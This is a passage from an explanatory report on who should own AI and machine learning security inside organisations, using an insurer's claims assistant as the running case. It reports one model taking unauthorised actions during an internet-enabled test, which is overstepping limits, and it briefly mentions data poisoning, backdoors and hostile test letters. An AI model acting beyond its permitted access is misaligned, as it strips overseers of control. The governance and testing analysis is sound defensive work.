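*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of how responsibility for machine learning security becomes unclear. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, and only one reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. Others thought the job belonged to a security programmer, the IT department, web developers or the company's owner. Data scientists often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and one data engineer didn't know what models the data was for. Data poisoning can be missed as a result, because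 it enters through one team's work and damages another's. However, the researchers recruited through a freelancing website, and freelancers may know less than permanent staff about who is responsible for what.

### What newer studies add

The most recent user study provides little evidence about responsibility, partly because its survey didn't cover who was responsible for security. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, and separately tested security exercises on 15 students. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The link with a security background could be due to chance, because the researchers ran six statistical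 tests on only 12 people.

Other recent work suggests that people are still confused about who is responsible. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants were certain that the AI provider was accountable, while others thought responsibility was unclear because so many parties contribute to a system. Staff in marketing and business development tended to assign responsibility to outside providers or the compliance department. Security staff are unsure too. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of language models in security operations, asked: "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible? The vendor?"

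Companies that use agents can pass responsibility for security to more people. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers often leave security to vague instructions in a prompt, or to users who can't fully assess the risk. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a survey in which only 14.4% of respondents reported that agents go live with full security and IT approval. Because this is a share of respondents, it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the overwhelming majority of agents enter production without adequate review. A company with 50 approved agents and one unapproved one might not count itself among the 14.4%.

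None of these studies repeats the earlier questions with a comparable sample, so they can't show whether companies have become better at assigning responsibility. But the systems have changed. In 2020, 18 of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study built their own models. A company that runs an agent on a rented model also has to settle what the provider, the agent's developer and the user must each do.

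### Four ways to organise the work

A company can give the work to a central AI security team, to specialists inside business units, to trained volunteers in each team, or to a committee. None of the studies above compares these designs, so the table is based mainly on reasoning.

| Design | What it should decide | Speed | Knowledge of the work | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
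| Central team | Release of high-risk systems | Good until a queue forms | Low | High | Other teams stop thinking about security |
| Specialists in units | Design and routine changes | Good, unless the specialist is away | High | Low if the unit's head sets their pay | They take the unit's side |
| Volunteers | Nothing alone; they advise and refer | Immediate | High | Low | Deadlines consume the time set aside |
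| Committee | Policy and disputes | Weeks | Mixed | Medium | No member feels responsible for the decision |

Placing specialists in business units can slow decisions because it splits the queue. Suppose each of four departments sends 3.2 requests a week and each of four reviewers can handle 4. If every department has its own reviewer, and requests and review times vary at random, the mean time to a decision is 1/(4 − 3.2) = 1.25 weeks. If the same four reviewers share one queue, the mean falls to about 0.44 weeks, because no reviewer sits idle while another department's requests pile up. Separate reviewers would have to work about 37% faster to match this, which their knowledge of the department may make possible for simple requests.

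Mink and colleagues recommend volunteer "champions" for machine learning security, because champions have improved security habits in ordinary software teams. But a volunteer may not know how to defend a model, so the researchers also recommend creating a formal role. One participant in their study estimated that three or four suitable experts would cost millions of dollars a year. A company that can't afford this can train someone already on its security team. The researchers also warn that appointing experts may encourage everyone else to leave security to them.

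When a committee meets monthly, the average request waits two weeks before anyone discusses it, and a single unanswered question adds another month. Such a committee is better suited to setting the thresholds for risk tiers than to approving systems.

A small central team at the insurer could make decisions about top-tier systems and train one volunteer in each department. Each volunteer needs protected time, perhaps half a day a week, and a direct contact in the central team. A committee would meet only to change policy.

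### Two public-sector failures

In 2023, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) report in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that staff across government were already using the tools by then to draft policy and letters. They blame a "governance vacuum". IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement units each have a formal mandate, but none of the mandates covers an official who opens a chatbot, so no unit is accountable when something goes wrong.

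Their paper is conceptual and doesn't trace a particular leak to a particular gap, but the case is still a useful test of the four designs. A central team that reviews submitted systems would have missed the problem, because staff don't submit their own use of chatbots for review. A committee could have issued the warning earlier if someone had told it what was happening. Volunteers would have been most likely to see colleagues using chatbots, but they would have needed someone with the authority to act. Therefore, whichever design a company chooses, the mandate should cover staff's use of AI as well as the systems the company runs.

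The main strength of specialists in business units is that their expertise is close to the work. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists in the risks of AI models, but Claude Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions when the institute gave it internet access for a test. A reviewer with no stake in running the test might have insisted on tighter limits.

### The three lines, and how banks check models

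Many companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility among three groups, called "lines". The first runs a system and its controls, the second sets the rules and checks that they are followed, and the third, internal audit, examines the work of both. At the insurer, the claims department and the platform team, which run the assistant, are the first line, the security function is the second, and the internal auditors, who report to the board, are the third.

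This division fails when the security function runs a control itself, because it would then be testing its own work. The head of security monitoring, for example, owns the review of the assistant's logs, so someone else should stage the misuse that tests that review. The same applies to AI tools that security staff use. A practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warned that colleagues start to skip their review of a model's output once the model has worked well for a while.

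Banks have long experience of independent checks on models. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance called SR 11-7, under which banks validate their models by checking that each one works as intended. The validators were generally staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Osterrieder's course slides on SR 11-7 use the "London Whale" case at JPMorgan Chase, in which traders changed a model to report less risk, as a warning. The slides place board oversight, a model risk committee and the three lines above the whole process.

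The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Validation should normally come before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

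The regulators now state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewer sits in the organisation, although they still warn about conflicting incentives between reporting lines. This helps small banks, which may not have a separate validation team. But a reviewer whose pay depends on the developer's manager will find it hard to be rigorous, so the insurer should keep reviewers and developers in separate reporting lines for its top tier of models.

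The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agents, so it wouldn't cover the claims assistant even at an American bank. The regulators planned to ask banks for information about their use of generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

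The insurer still needs the three qualities in whoever writes its hostile test letters, but that person has to do more than a bank's validators usually do. Comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes can show that the model has become inaccurate, but would probably miss a backdoor.

### Who can stop a release

Security staff often ask for a veto over releases. The main argument is that claimants could lose a lot from a leak but have no say in the decision, while the department gains from an early release. Business goals also tend to take priority when they conflict with security. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt. Even a company with a strict rule may relax it under pressure, as LiteLLM did with its release approvals to get fixes out faster.

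The case against a veto is that it gives the decision to a security chief who is blamed for leaks but gets no credit for savings. Suppose a system would save $200,000 a year and carries a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so running the system leaves the company $150,000 better off on average, but the security chief still has good reason to refuse it. A department head judged only on savings has the opposite bias, and would approve the system even if the chance of a loss were 10% and the expected loss $500,000.

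Refusing a system can also increase the risk. If a system built in secret is four times as dangerous as the same system approved with proper conditions, refusal reduces the expected loss only if departments secretly build fewer than a quarter of the systems they are refused. A veto therefore works best where the company can detect systems built without approval.

A temporary stop is a better compromise. The head of AI security could halt any top-tier release for five working days by giving a written reason. If the department still objects, the chief operating officer, who answers for both the savings and the losses, decides in writing before the five days are up. The board should see how often the chief operating officer overrules security, because the stop is useless if that happens every time and amounts to a veto if it never does.

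Whoever accepts a risk in writing should have the power to reduce it and a budget that would lose money if the harm occurred. The head of claims meets both conditions for the assistant, up to a limit. Security staff should describe the risk but not accept it, because they can't change how the department works. The written estimate must include claimants' losses as well as the company's. An unlawful system remains unlawful even if someone has accepted the risk in writing.

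Charging departments for the damage could discourage them from bypassing approval, but it would also give them a strong reason to conceal leaks. In the earlier example, a department that bypassed approval gained $43,200 and exposed the company to an expected loss of $100,000. Its head would be worse off only if the department's budget bore more than about 43% of the loss, which for a $500,000 leak would be $215,000. Charging a fee for each registered system would discourage registration. The company should therefore pay centrally for shared controls such as the registry and gateway, and charge departments only for what is specific to their own system, such as the time handlers spend checking drafts.

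Business unit heads should be judged on whether their units bypass security controls, but not by a simple count of unapproved systems, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop looking. A head who reports three unapproved systems should score better than one who reports none but whose unit is found to have one in a scan.

### Decisions about the claims assistant

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends assigning nine duties before deployment, so that nobody has to work out after an incident who was responsible for what. The table applies these duties to the rebuilt assistant and adds risk acceptance, shutdown and restart.

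| Duty or decision | Who decides | Who checks or can object |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Claims technology manager | Head of the machine learning platform, who controls the registry |
| Data stewardship | Claims data manager | Data protection lead |
| Validation | Security testing lead | Internal audit repeats some tests |
| Deployment approval | Head of AI security | Head of claims can appeal to the chief operating officer |
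| Acceptance of the remaining risk | Head of claims up to a set limit, then the chief operating officer | Head of AI security describes the risk in writing |
| Daily operation | Head of claims | Head of security monitoring |
| Incident response | Head of security monitoring | Chief operating officer |
| Shutdown | Head of claims or the security analyst on duty, either one alone | Chief operating officer reviews it the next day |
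| Restart | Head of claims and head of AI security together | Chief operating officer, if they disagree |
| Redress for claimants | Head of complaints | Legal department |
| Notifying regulators | Data protection lead | Legal department advises |
| Independent audit | Head of internal audit | The board's audit committee |

One person can shut the assistant down, because an unnecessary stop only means some hours of drafting by hand. Restarting it requires two people, since the department will want it back before anyone fully understands what went wrong. The head of claims has no say in notifying regulators, because a report could embarrass the department. Redress is easy to forget, but a claimant who lost money through a manipulated draft needs an answer from someone who did not approve the draft.

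*SecMLOps* (2026) assigns security duties to every role, from the business stakeholder who sets policy to the engineers who automate releases. This list is useful for training and job descriptions, but it doesn't settle disputes, so organisations still need to name someone responsible for each decision.

The model's supplier doesn't appear in the table because the insurer runs an open-weight model itself. If it rented one, the contract could make the provider responsible for securing the service and reporting incidents. The insurer would still decide which files the assistant may open and who checks its drafts.

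The insurer can test the allocation of responsibility in an hour. Someone describes a manipulated payment discovered at six o'clock on a Friday evening and asks each person named in the table, separately, who may shut the assistant down. If their answers differ, the allocation has not been put into practice.

### Five measures and how people can game them

The board also needs to know whether the security function is doing its job. Each of these measures is useful, but a function under pressure could improve its results on any of them without improving security.

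| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval time for reviewed requests | Send forms back with questions to restart the clock | Count from the first submission, and report the slowest tenth too |
| Share of discovered systems already in the inventory | Search only well-run departments | Internal audit chooses where to look |
| Exceptions past their original end date | Renew them, or set distant end dates | Count renewed exceptions as overdue, and report the average length granted |
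| Share of planted attacks that staff or controls catch | Plant obvious ones, or warn people | Someone outside the security function designs and times them |
| Time to shut a system down in a rehearsal | Announce the date, or stop the clock when the screen goes blank | Give no warning, and stop the clock when the last credential fails |

Approval time should be measured only for requests that people review. If 70% of requests follow the pre-approved path and take minutes, the median for all requests will be minutes, even if the other 30% take three months.

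The inventory measure can also give a rough estimate of how many systems remain hidden. Suppose the inventory lists 90 systems, and a separate search finds 40, of which 30 are on the list. The inventory may then cover about three-quarters of all systems, which would make the total about 120 (90 × 40/30). About 30 systems would be unlisted, and the search has found 10 of them, leaving about 20 hidden. This assumes that registered and unregistered systems are equally easy to find. Unregistered ones are probably harder, so the true number is likely to be higher.

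The table excludes the number of security incidents because better monitoring can raise it. The board should still ask for that number but should not pay anyone a bonus for reducing it.
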